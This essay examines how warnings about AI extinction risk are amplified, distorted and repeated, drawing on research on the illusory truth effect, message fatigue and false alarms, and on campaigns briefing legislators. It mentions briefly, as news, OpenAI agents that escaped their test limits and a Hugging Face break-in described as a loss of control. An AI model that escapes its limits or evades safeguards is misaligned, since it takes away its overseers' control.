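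The most general account is the social amplification of risk framework, which Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed in 1988. They wanted to explain why the public worries a lot about some hazards that specialists consider minor and little about some they consider serious. A report of a hazard passes through a series of "stations", such as scientists, journalists, campaign groups, officials and friends. Each selects some of the information, adds an interpretation and strengthens or weakens the signal. The public's response can lead to boycotts or new laws, which also become news. Hubinger, the BBC and Observator News were all stations. The framework describes the events of September 2026 well, but it would describe almost any scare well, and it doesn't predict which part of a message people will keep.

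Syharat, Zaghi and Motaref (2026), in *The guarded engagement loop*, apply the framework to everyday use of AI. They propose that people who have heard a great deal about AI's dangers give chatbots less information and stop after one poor answer, so they get worse answers, which confirm their distrust. If these people give up on AI, fewer stories of successful use circulate to counter the alarming ones. This is a theory without new data, and it concerns privacy and unreliability rather than extinction.

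Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues tested amplification in 2015, using an antibacterial chemical instead of AI. They gave the first person in a chain of ten information about the chemical's benefits and harms, and each person described it to the next. The messages became shorter and less accurate along the chain. Impressions of the chemical's danger were passed on more faithfully than the facts, because people adjusted the message to fit what they already thought. A researcher could repeat this with Hubinger's two posts and count how many people it takes before "present models" or "within the next decade" disappears.

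Viewers shorten a video themselves when they stop watching early, whereas a written post puts the whole text in front of the reader at once. A caveat in the last seconds of Trazzi's most popular TikTok clip would have reached fewer than one viewer in six.

### Needless alarm or an honest report

Some critics wish that Hubinger had never published a number. Gold recommends a response by the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who considers it irresponsible for technologists to spread fear in this way. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", so the public has to trust a reputation instead of a method. She also thinks such claims draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing, though the experiments on extinction headlines found little sign of that. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN that people have to be able to prove or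 disprove scientific claims. James Hammitt, who directs Harvard's Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, so some of the alarm may have come from unfamiliarity.

Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes cyberattacks on infrastructure and biological risks seriously. After September, he expected people who want faster development to dismiss all safety work as the delusion of "doomers", leaving little room for anyone who worries about AI but doesn't expect it to kill everybody. He still credits Hubinger with being clear, since "kill all humans" is unambiguous.

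Other commentators thought the public had learned something true. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that the estimate is personal, not a measurement, and that plenty of serious researchers would put it far lower. It was news because the person whose job is to solve the problem at a leading company had publicly put the odds of extinction above one in ten and admitted that the company had no plan. Axios noted that many readers had taken the post for a communications blunder or fear marketing, although influential people in AI had been making similar estimates for years. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026).

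Axios also describes how people inside and outside AI companies understand the number differently. Inside, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, while almost nobody outside would accept such odds from a drug or a nuclear reactor. The outsiders' reading has some merit, because if Hubinger really believes there is at least a 10% chance that everyone dies, it hardly matters to them whether the figure came from a calculation or from intuition.

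The posts are good evidence of what some people at Anthropic believe but poor evidence of how large the risk is. Reporters who presented them as evidence of belief did the public a service, and senators from both parties were responding within two days. Reporters who wrote "10% by 2030" as though it were a measurement caused alarm that the posts did not justify. Excerpting also partly explains Fortune's (2026) complaint that warnings like Coxon's leave people anxious and unsure what to do. His thread had proposed agreements to slow down and possibly a temporary ban, but people who saw only the sentence about dying by the end of the decade would not have known this.

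### Checking a quoted estimate

A reader or reporter can check an estimate by finding the original and asking what outcome, period and conditions the speaker meant, what the estimate is based on, and how the speaker qualified it. Checking Hubinger's estimate this way takes a few minutes.

| Check | Hubinger's estimate |
|---|---|
| Original | A reply to Coxon on X, with a follow-up |
| Outcome | AI kills all humans; loss of control that people survive doesn't count |
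| Period | The next decade, so until about September 2036 |
| Conditions | None stated; he presumably assumes that safety work continues |
| Basis | Personal judgement, with no calculation; he cites the lack of a plan for superintelligence and faster self-improvement than expected |
| Caveats | The risk from present models is low; the estimate is his own, not Anthropic's; more than 10% is a minimum |

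A reporter could write: "Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036. He is worried about future superintelligence, not today's models, and has not explained how he arrived at the figure." This is still alarming and is short enough for a news bulletin.

The check won't always give such a clear result. The second step is enough to remove Amodei's range from a table of extinction estimates. For Hinton's, a reporter has to choose one interview and quote the outcome he gave there. If nobody can find the original, it is safest to leave the number out.

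Speakers can prevent some of the damage. Writing "more than" instead of ">" would probably have prevented KSL's error, and a year would have been clearer than "the next decade" beside Coxon's "end of the decade". Caveats are safer in the same post as the number, because someone who shares a screenshot of that post may never have seen a follow-up. On video, caveats should come before the number, while people are still watching. A speaker who has arranged an interview in advance, as Coxon had, can also publish a longer explanation first and give the reporter a link to it.

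Asking a colleague to pick the ten most alarming words from a draft helps a writer see what others will quote. This applies to comparisons as much as to numbers. In a long interview with CBS, Coxon said the development of AI "doesn't look that different from" *The Terminator*, and CBS used the line to summarize the story (CBS News, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough"*). Tom's Guide reassured its readers that researchers are mostly not worried about self-aware androids.

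Hubinger could have put nearly everything in the table into one post: "My own guess, not Anthropic's: more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036. Today's models are low-risk. I fear AI that improves itself into something far smarter than us, because nobody yet knows how to make it safe." That fits within X's 280-character limit for ordinary posts. People could still quote the first sentence alone, but a screenshot of the post would include the reason and the caveats along with the number.

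## What repetition does

Repeating a warning about AI can reach people who missed it, make the claim feel truer to people who have already heard it, and show everyone how many others hold the view. A campaign can have one of these effects without the others, and none of them depends on whether the warning is right.

### Reaching people who have not heard it

Suppose that each release of a message reaches a random 5% of the population. Any one person has a 95% chance of missing each release, so after 20 releases:

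heard it never: 0.95^20 ≈ 36%

heard it exactly once: 20 × 0.05 × 0.95^19 ≈ 38%

heard it more than once: 100% − 36% − 38% ≈ 26%

If a message is repeated 20 times and reaches a new random 5% of the public each time, about 64% will have heard it at least once. If it reaches the same 5% every time, 95% will never have heard it and the rest will have heard it 20 times. Most audiences are somewhere in between, with regular followers and a few newcomers.

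| Who sees each release | At least once | More than once | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 5% | 64% | 26% | 36% |
| The same 4%, plus a random 1% from everyone else | 22% | 6% | 78% |
| The same 5% | 5% | 5% | 95% |

All three rows have the same total number of views, one per inhabitant, so a campaign's organizers can't tell from that total alone which row describes their campaign. They could find out by asking a random sample of people whether they have ever come across the claim.

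Even with a random audience, each release reaches fewer new people than the one before. The first reaches 5% of the population for the first time, the twentieth reaches only another 1.9%, and it takes 45 releases to reach 90%. After 20 releases, almost three-quarters of people have heard the message at most once. A speaker who is sick of her own argument has heard it far more often than most of her listeners. Her colleagues have too, because they all follow one another. They are therefore poor judges of whether the public needs to hear it again.

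### Why a repeated claim feels truer

In a typical experiment, people read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days". Later they rate the truth of a longer list that mixes these statements with new ones. On average, they rate the repeated statements as truer. This is the illusory truth effect, which psychologists first reported in 1977 and have since found in people aged 5 to 80.

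The usual explanation for why repetition makes a statement seem truer is that people read familiar sentences more easily and take that ease as a sign of truth. This habit is often sensible, because an event has one correct account and many possible wrong ones, so people tend to meet the correct one more often. But it also misleads them when they rate a statement as truer because it is in an easily readable font, which has no bearing on its truth. Researchers have reversed the effect by getting people to associate easy reading with falsehood.

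Another explanation is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the parts of a statement, and a statement whose parts fit together seems truer. Someone may know what an AI system is and what an off switch is without ever having connected the two. Each time she hears that a superintelligent AI would resist being switched off, the link between these ideas gets stronger. The two explanations are compatible, since a statement with well-connected parts is also easier to process.

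On either account, a paraphrase should work about as well as an exact copy if it keeps the meaning. But claims can change as they spread, and a person who keeps seeing "10% by 2030" becomes familiar with that version rather than with what Hubinger wrote.

### How large the effect is

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some researchers never published disappointing results. After correction for this, the average effect was g = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44.

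Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings vary. If the standard deviation is 0.7 on a six-point scale, a g of 0.37 is a rise of about a quarter of a point. At that g, a randomly chosen repeated statement would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

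Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) catalogued 93 articles in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* and concluded that nobody could do a valid meta-analysis of the whole literature, because too many articles left out the necessary statistics. For their meta-analysis, Ye and colleagues excluded 27 of those articles and had to estimate the standard deviation for 136 of their 366 results. When they tried the lowest and highest values they considered plausible, the average ranged only from 0.35 to 0.44. The missing statistics therefore seem to make little difference to the average, but it combines very different experiments, most of which used trivia.

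The effect depended heavily on what people did when they first met a statement and what they learned about it.

| Circumstance | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People judged whether the statement was true when they first saw it | 0.10 |
| They did an unrelated task with it, such as rating its interest | 0.42 |
| They just read or heard it | 0.47 |
| The statement was a news headline | 0.17 |
| The statement was trivia or general knowledge | 0.41 |
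| Something indicated that it was false | −0.18 |
| Something indicated that it was true | 0.70 |

Repetition hardly affected people who asked themselves at the start whether a statement was true, though some studies suggest that this protection fades after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no measurable difference. Telling people afterwards that a particular statement was false led them to rate it as much less true than new statements. Labels such as "disputed" had almost no effect. There were only seven results for later correction and five for labels.

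An editor who doubts a claim about AI should therefore explain what is wrong with it instead of attaching a label. The editor could also phrase the headline as a question, because Ye and colleagues note that repetition has not reliably made such headlines seem truer. By the tenth encounter, "Will AI kill us all?" is probably less misleading than "AI will kill us all."

### From the first showing to the twenty-seventh

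Few experiments repeat anything more than three times. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. A week later, participants rated how true the statements were on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Times shown | Average rating, first experiment | Average rating, second experiment |
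|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, the first showing added 0.62 points, the next eight together added 0.52, and the last eighteen added 0.09. Hassan and Barber found that a logarithmic curve fitted better than a straight line. On such a curve, each doubling of the number of showings adds roughly the same amount, so going from 10 showings to 20 adds about as much as going from 20 to 40.

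The final samples had only 51 and 57 people, too few to show whether ratings still rise after the ninth showing. Participants also saw all the repetitions in a single session of about an hour, and nobody was trying to persuade them of anything. With those reservations, the result suggests, as does the arithmetic of reach, that a campaign gains more from telling someone its claim for the first time than from repeating it to someone who has already heard it nine times.

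### Opinions, absurd claims and claims people oppose

Repetition might have less effect on a forecast that AI will kill everyone than on trivia, because the forecast is a judgement, because many people find it absurd, or because some are already committed to rejecting it.

Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, tested whether repetition makes opinions seem truer, in three experiments with 552 participants. When people sorted statements by topic, such as sport or science, repetition later raised their truth ratings of opinions by about 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. When they sorted the statements into facts and opinions, repetition raised the ratings of facts but not of opinions. Riesthuis and Woods also report that people rated some repeated opinions as less true than new ones. But this comparison included only the repeated statements that each participant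 had recognised as opinions, while it included all the new ones. People may rate obvious opinions low anyway, so this selection could explain the lower ratings.

The absence of an effect is more convincing, and speakers and reporters can use it. Listeners can tell that "My own guess is more than 10%" is an opinion, whereas "AI has a 10% chance of killing us" sounds like a fact. If these results carry over to forecasts, people who often hear the first version should be less likely to mistake familiarity for evidence.

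Researchers disagree about whether repetition makes absurd claims seem truer. Ye and colleagues list extremely implausible statements among those for which it does not reliably do so, and the standard example is that the Earth is a perfect square. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite experiments in which repetition made even highly implausible statements seem truer. Both could be right if the effect is small, because nearly everyone gives a square Earth the lowest rating and a slight increase is hard to detect. Repetition alone is unlikely to do much to persuade a listener who finds an AI takeover equally ridiculous, because she also needs a reason to think it possible.

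Repetition can make a claim more believable even to people whose existing beliefs contradict it. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024), Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues presented people who accept climate science with a mixture of claims, some consistent with the science and some typical of sceptics. Fifteen minutes later, the participants rated those claims along with new ones. They trusted the scientific claims more, but seeing a sceptical claim once before raised its rating by about half a point on a six-point scale, and the scientific claims gained a similar amount. The effect appeared even among the participants most alarmed about climate change.

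No comparable experiment exists for AI, but repetition probably helps both sides. "AI could kill everyone" is now a familiar claim, and so is the reply that people have always panicked about new technology. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* supports that reply with examples of scribes who destroyed printing presses and newspapers that feared radio. Familiarity isn't evidence that either claim is true. A reader who finds one obviously right can ask whether she has seen an argument for it or has just heard it many times.

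Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* makes a broader version of this point about September 2026. It argues that the AI industry has drawn on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines that prepared people to believe the warnings. This is plausible, though the stories can't explain why earlier warnings got far less attention.

### Wear-out and irritation

Advertisers say an advertisement "wears in" while repetition helps it and "wears out" once repetition stops helping or does harm. Hassan and Barber cite a meta-analysis in which attitudes improved up to about 10 exposures and then declined. Another found that people's liking for something initially neutral keeps growing for about 62 exposures. There is no reason to expect either number to apply to a warning about extinction, which is neither neutral nor pleasant.

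Repetition can backfire when people see a motive behind it. Koch and Zerback gave people a newspaper interview in which the founder of a microcredit scheme claimed one, three, five or seven times that microcredits had reduced poverty. Repetition directly made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them, so they trusted the speaker less and the claim lost credibility. Psychologists call this resistance to pressure reactance. Seven mentions are clumsy in one interview, but might not have aroused suspicion if spread over several months.

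In *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time* (Skurka and Keating, 2024), people saw daily advertisements against distracted driving, or unrelated control messages, for nearly two weeks. The advertisements made people think more about the subject and provoked more reactance, but did not change their attitudes or tire them out. Reactance did not build up over the two weeks, though anger rose with each exposure. Attitudes may have stayed the same because almost everybody already agrees that drivers should watch the road.

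Frightening messages do not necessarily lose their effect quickly when repeated. *Fanning the flames or burning out?* (2023) describes two experiments with daily news stories about climate change. Over seven days, readers' fear and intention to act rose until about the sixth exposure and then levelled off, while the importance they personally attached to the issue kept rising. But the changes were small, and they were much the same whether the stories were highly or mildly threatening, so the degree of threat can't explain them. Part of the rise may have come from answering questions about climate change every day for a week.

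The audience may matter more than the number of times it hears a message. In *Two faces of message repetition*, So and Song repeatedly showed 845 people messages about limiting climate change. With each exposure, people who were favourable from the start found the messages easier to take in and less tiring, and became more persuaded. The opposite happened with unfavourable people. Harvard Chan School's *Lessons learned* describes the two groups as people with favourable and unfavourable attitudes to scientific authority. It advises campaigners to repeat a message to those who agree and to find another approach for those who don't.

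Jiang and colleagues, who found that sceptical claims gained credibility even among people who accept climate science, repeated single sentences once and asked only how true they were. So and Song repeated whole messages and measured persuasion. The two results need not conflict, because a person can find a sentence more plausible after seeing it before and still resent the campaign that keeps sending it to her. A Silicon Valley engineer who thinks AI risk is nonsense may well react this way to a fifth video about superintelligence, particularly if he already distrusts the people who made it.

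Researchers use the term message fatigue for the boredom and exhaustion people feel when they think they have had too many similar messages. According to *Meta-Analytic Evidence That Message Fatigue is Associated With Unintended Persuasive Outcomes* (2024), this fatigue tends to accompany results that campaigners did not want. It is less clear which causes which, because most studies question people only once, as Li and Shen (2026) point out in *On the Impact of Chronic Message Fatigue on Informational and Behavioral Outcomes*. Fatigue may make people resist a message, or people who dislike a message may tire of it sooner.

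Repetition can also make persuasion last longer without making it stronger. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* describes an experiment in which 2,588 people saw either one or three messages about climate change. Three messages were no more persuasive than one at first, but a week later durability was 83% after three messages and 32% after one. After eight weeks the advantage had disappeared, and only 6–8% of people remained persuaded in either case. Nobody became more hostile, and Democrats and Republicans reacted alike. Repeating a message shortly before a vote or a public consultation may therefore be worthwhile, but the repetition will have little direct effect a few months later.

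### How many people seem to agree

Repetition by different people also shows an audience what others believe. A researcher who fears that AI could cause human extinction may keep quiet because she expects her colleagues to laugh, and they may be keeping quiet for the same reason. The 2023 Statement on AI Risk was meant to end this silence.

Suppose ten colleagues are all worried about AI. One would speak up alone, another would do so once one person has, another once two have, and so on. A single post then leads all ten to speak. But if the second person needs to hear from two colleagues instead of one, she stays silent, and so do the other eight. The public then hears one warning instead of ten, even though the ten people's opinions about AI are the same.

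So ten posts by ten people can have an effect that ten posts by one campaigner cannot. But if the ten people copied one another, their posts are still weak evidence about the danger. Undisclosed paid posts are even weaker evidence, since one sponsor may be behind them all.

Telling people what experts think can persuade them. ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* summarises an experiment on 13,000 Americans in which the most successful messages stressed the scientific consensus on climate change and warned against fake debates about it. These messages changed beliefs but not donations. People who warn about AI can't use this approach directly, because AI researchers have no such consensus on extinction.

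### False alarms

People who hear warning after warning and see no disaster may stop listening. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) accuses the industry of raising alarms for years to advertise the power of its products. He mentions lost jobs, "unimaginable risks" and loss of control, and concludes that none of this has happened.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts replies to the general charge of crying wolf in *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than responding to a false alarm, then up to 99 false alarms are worth responding to in order to prevent one attack. People usually warn about very bad events while they are still unlikely, so most good warnings will be followed by nothing. Someone who correctly sees a 5% chance of disaster five times has a 77% chance (0.95^5) of looking wrong every time,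 so five false alarms are poor evidence against her. They would be strong evidence against someone who had put the chance at 50% each time, because if he were right, there would have been only a 3% chance of five false alarms.

Grace's figure of 99 assumes that villagers respond as well to the hundredth alarm as to the first. Suppose instead that each false alarm makes a tenth of the remaining villagers stop responding, a rate invented for illustration. After ten false alarms, only 35% still respond, and the break-even point falls from 99 false alarms to 16. A reader of *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* made this objection, arguing that if the public overreacts to failed warnings, it is reasonable to save one's credibility for when it is most needed. Settling how often to warn about AI would require measuring the real rate.

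Warnings about successive AI models arguably fit the pattern. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, coverage immediately focused on the decision to withhold it, and few outlets simply reported the research. OpenAI released the full model later that year, and it is weak by today's standards. Laboratories have also released many systems more powerful than GPT-4, the limit proposed in the 2023 pause letter, and civilisation has not collapsed. Someone who remembers only the headlines could reasonably conclude that people always expect the danger to arrive with the next model.

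Also, few of these warnings predicted a catastrophe from a particular model. In 2019 OpenAI was worried about fake text, not extinction. The pause letter asked for time to prepare, which is not the same as predicting disaster without it. Jones's list also includes Bill Gates's promise to eradicate spam and Elon Musk's plan to put a man on Mars. These failed boasts count against the industry's optimism as much as its fears. Jones was writing a few months after the Hugging Face break-in, which was far from a catastrophe but was a small loss of control of the sort people had warned about.

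Every past warning of extinction will look like a false alarm, whether or not the danger was real, because anyone looking back on it is alive. Survival is still some evidence against the danger, but often not much. Hubinger's estimate of just over 10% implies almost a 90% chance that everyone will be alive in September 2036, while a sceptic's estimate of 1% implies a 99% chance. If everyone is alive then, the outcome would favour the sceptic by only about 1.1 to 1. It would count heavily against anyone who had been 90% sure of extinction by that date.

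On balance, the charge is fair when a speaker implied that a specific system or year would bring disaster, and mostly unfair when the speaker gave a low probability or no date. But the public may not draw this distinction, and trust depends on what people think the warning was. Grace suggests recording predictions and scoring them. For AI, that means predicting events that people would survive and could check, such as whether agents will evade a given kind of safeguard by a given year. A speaker can also say in advance what she does not expect: "I don't think this model is dangerous, and I'd be surprised if the next one were, but I am worried about the ones after that."

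False alarms can also hurt people who didn't raise them. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says that many risks from AI are real and that a constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse. If the public comes to treat all warnings about AI as one campaign, a failed prediction of extinction could lead people to stop listening to a fraud investigator too.

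### The missing experiment on AI

Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment that repeated warnings about AI over several weeks and tracked people's opinions. Studies of AI messages have tested single exposures. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70% at Soares's talk at Harvard. Nobody knows what effect a second talk would have had, or how much of the rise remained a month later.

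A good experiment would randomly assign people to groups and send each person one short text a week for four weeks. Comparing the groups would isolate different effects of repetition.

| Group | Texts over four weeks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Four neutral texts about AI | Shows the effect of thinking about AI and answering questions |
| Single warning | One warning and three neutral texts | Shows what one exposure does |
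| One speaker | The same warning four times from the same person | Shows the effect of repetition itself |
| Four speakers | The same warning from four different people | Shows the effect of apparent agreement |
| New arguments | Four different arguments from the same person | Shows whether variety prevents fatigue |
| Reassurance | The same reassuring claim four times from the same person | Shows whether repetition helps both sides |

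The researchers would measure participants' estimates of the risk, their trust in the speakers and their irritation. They would also ask participants to explain the argument in their own words, because a claim can feel truer to people who have forgotten the reasons for it. They should repeat these questions one week and eight weeks after the last text, since the climate experiment showed that an advantage can vanish in between. To test the effect of false alarms, they could warn some participants of a minor problem on a given date, such as a chatbot failure, and see whether those participants take the next warning less seriously after the problem doesn't occur.

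The main obstacle is the number of respondents needed. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Persuasion* that the effect of one partisan news article or clip can last up to a week, but they estimated that detecting the accumulated effect of several would take an unrealistic number of respondents. The design above would need about 1,570 people in each group, or 9,420 in all, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups. Li and Shen lost half their respondents between two surveys, and with similar losses the researchers would have to recruit nearly 19,000 people.

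A study that measured only perceived truth would need far fewer participants, because each person can rate some claims she has seen before and some she hasn't, and so serve as her own comparison. Riesthuis and Woods needed only about 180 people per experiment for this reason. A research group could replace their statements about zips and refrigerators with warnings and reassurances about AI, and wait a week before asking for the ratings.

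## Speaking to legislators and officials

Legislators can do more about AI than almost anyone in a television audience, but they have little time to think about it. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) reports that British MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom spend their days on constituents' problems, and that some members of the House of Lords have none. García Martínez leads the parliamentary work of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. Some 80–85% of the parliamentarians she briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of a chatbot. One aide told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes.

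Aides often decide what reaches a legislator, and few of them know much more about AI than the legislator does. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez quotes an advocate in Washington who found that people in at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn that whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. A parliamentarian once interrupted García Martínez to ask what to do about the problem, since it was possible to go home "very aware" and still not know. She now mentions practical steps much earlier in her conversations with lawmakers.

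Legislators also have to think about voters, who may ask them to explain a signature, and about the other side's lobbyists. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, found that industry outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one in the British science ministry's meetings on AI.

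### Private briefings

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started in late 2024. By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and the rest to staff. By 5 May, 125 parliamentarians had signed the campaign's statement, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Fortune (2026) reported more than 125 signatories at the end of July.

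García Martínez starts by handing a parliamentarian the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. She waits while the parliamentarian reads the names, then explains what worries the signers. She relies on their authority because, if she announced that AI could cause extinction, the parliamentarian would ask how, and she would have to prove it as a stranger. When someone objects that company heads are hyping their products, she points out that Hinton left Google to speak out. She also brings newspaper articles, which people often ask to keep, and a poll in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. She avoids jargon and offers short sentences that a politician can repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built".

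The first ten supporters were the hardest to win. Once she had 40 or 50, they began introducing her to colleagues. A background in computer science or a child working in technology mattered more than party, although she had expected big differences between parties.

People signed ControlAI's statement even though MPs and aides had warned that nobody would sign one containing the word "extinction". The wording makes signing easier than that word suggests, because the statement attributes the concern about extinction to Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads. The signers themselves assert only that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and they ask for binding regulation. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely, or who opposes the ban that ControlAI now wants, could still sign it.

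About 48.5% of the parliamentarians who were not yet supporters signed after a meeting. At that rate, roughly 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so dozens of the 125 who signed probably did so without a meeting. The calculation comes from members of a group who disclose that it collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found it. The calculation also lacks a comparison group, and people who accept a briefing on AI risk may be easier to persuade than those who ignore the invitation.

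Signatures have led to debates and amendments but not yet to a law. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed letting the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government rejected this "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

A claim can lose its qualifications in a parliament as easily as on X. In the House of Lords on 8 January 2026, a peer cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as giving a 10–25% chance of AI "destroying humanity" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Amodei's range also covers catastrophes that many people would survive. Advocates who give a legislator a number should put its definition on the same page.

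### Hearings and closed forums

In a public hearing, legislators choose the questions and can change the subject without meaning to. OpenAI's Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, Gary Marcus, then pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman said only then that the industry could do significant harm to the world. A witness who means extinction should correct such a paraphrase at once, because it goes into the record.

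Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI, according to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023). He held nine closed-door forums instead. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), he announced that the eighth, on 6 December 2023, would cover "doomsday scenarios", with an hour for long-term risks and an hour for solutions.

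People in the room told Axios that he began by asking everyone for their p(doom), which one participant called "kind of surreal". The answers varied widely, and some people declined to give one (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023).

Schumer said afterwards that some participants were less alarmed than he had expected. This depended partly on the guest list. Axios (2023) named Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, but also Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Omaar, another guest, used *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* to urge policymakers to stay clear-eyed about grandiose and uncertain claims.

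*Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (Schumer, 2023) lists among the points of agreement that AI poses immediate and long-term risks if left unchecked, which hardly anyone would dispute. Fortune (2023) reports that by the end of the month Schumer was calling comprehensive legislation "exceedingly ambitious". A closed forum lets people speak frankly, but the public has to rely on anonymous accounts of what they said.

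### Assessment reports

A written assessment lets an official cite a large group of experts instead of one campaigner. The best-known example is the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than 100 experts help to write. The 2026 edition, published in February, gives no headline probability of catastrophe and recommends no particular policies. It concludes that current systems lack the capabilities needed for loss of control but are improving in relevant areas, and that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

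Nobody can turn "experts disagree" into a headline about a 10% chance of extinction, and experts who would never agree on a number can all accept it. It also avoids basing policy on probabilities that critics consider too unreliable. But an official can't tell from this wording whether the experts are arguing about 0.1% versus 1% or 1% versus 50%, and those disagreements call for very different budgets.

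Careful wording does not stop a politician from drawing a stronger conclusion. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited the 2025 edition at the Munich Security Conference for the possibility of danger from the models themselves. He then said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs".

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the government's AI Security Institute believes, without being certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham called this a "tipping point" (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

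10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes Burnham's warning to a briefing from the institute and conversations with the heads of AI laboratories. Of the political reactions that autumn, this one has the clearest documented source. Public alarm may have affected when Burnham asked for advice, but the Downing Street account doesn't mention it.

### Bans that were already on the way

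Coxon's post on the night of 8 September can't explain the political activity that came before it. On 4 September a Commons committee wrote to the AI minister about the OpenAI agents that escaped their test limits in July (*House of Commons' AI safety and ARIA governance (2026)*). ControlAI published its draft law against superintelligence on 7 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it the next day. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published a few hours before Coxon's post, described efforts in both Britain and the United States.

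On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government refused, and bills without its support rarely become law. The outcry may have increased the number of signatures. But ControlAI had spent almost two years recruiting supporters in Parliament, so we can't tell from the date alone how much difference Coxon made.

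Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September. The Future of Life Institute organised the event, and nearly 300 people attended. It lasted all day and took place in a hotel-sized ballroom, so planning had almost certainly begun before Coxon resigned.

Sanders and Bannon agreed more about the industry than about remedies. Sanders wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China to pause advanced AI. Bannon told the audience, "We're not doomers," and wanted Chinese nationals out of American laboratories, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). A government probably could not do both at once. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the following day, but it is not known whether the assembly or the outcry persuaded her.

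The same WKAR report has a clearer example of politicians responding to voters. The House planned a vote on protecting households from higher electricity prices caused by data centres. The reporter called the planned vote a nod to voters' anxiety about AI. Congress seems to have responded to public anger fastest on electricity bills.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

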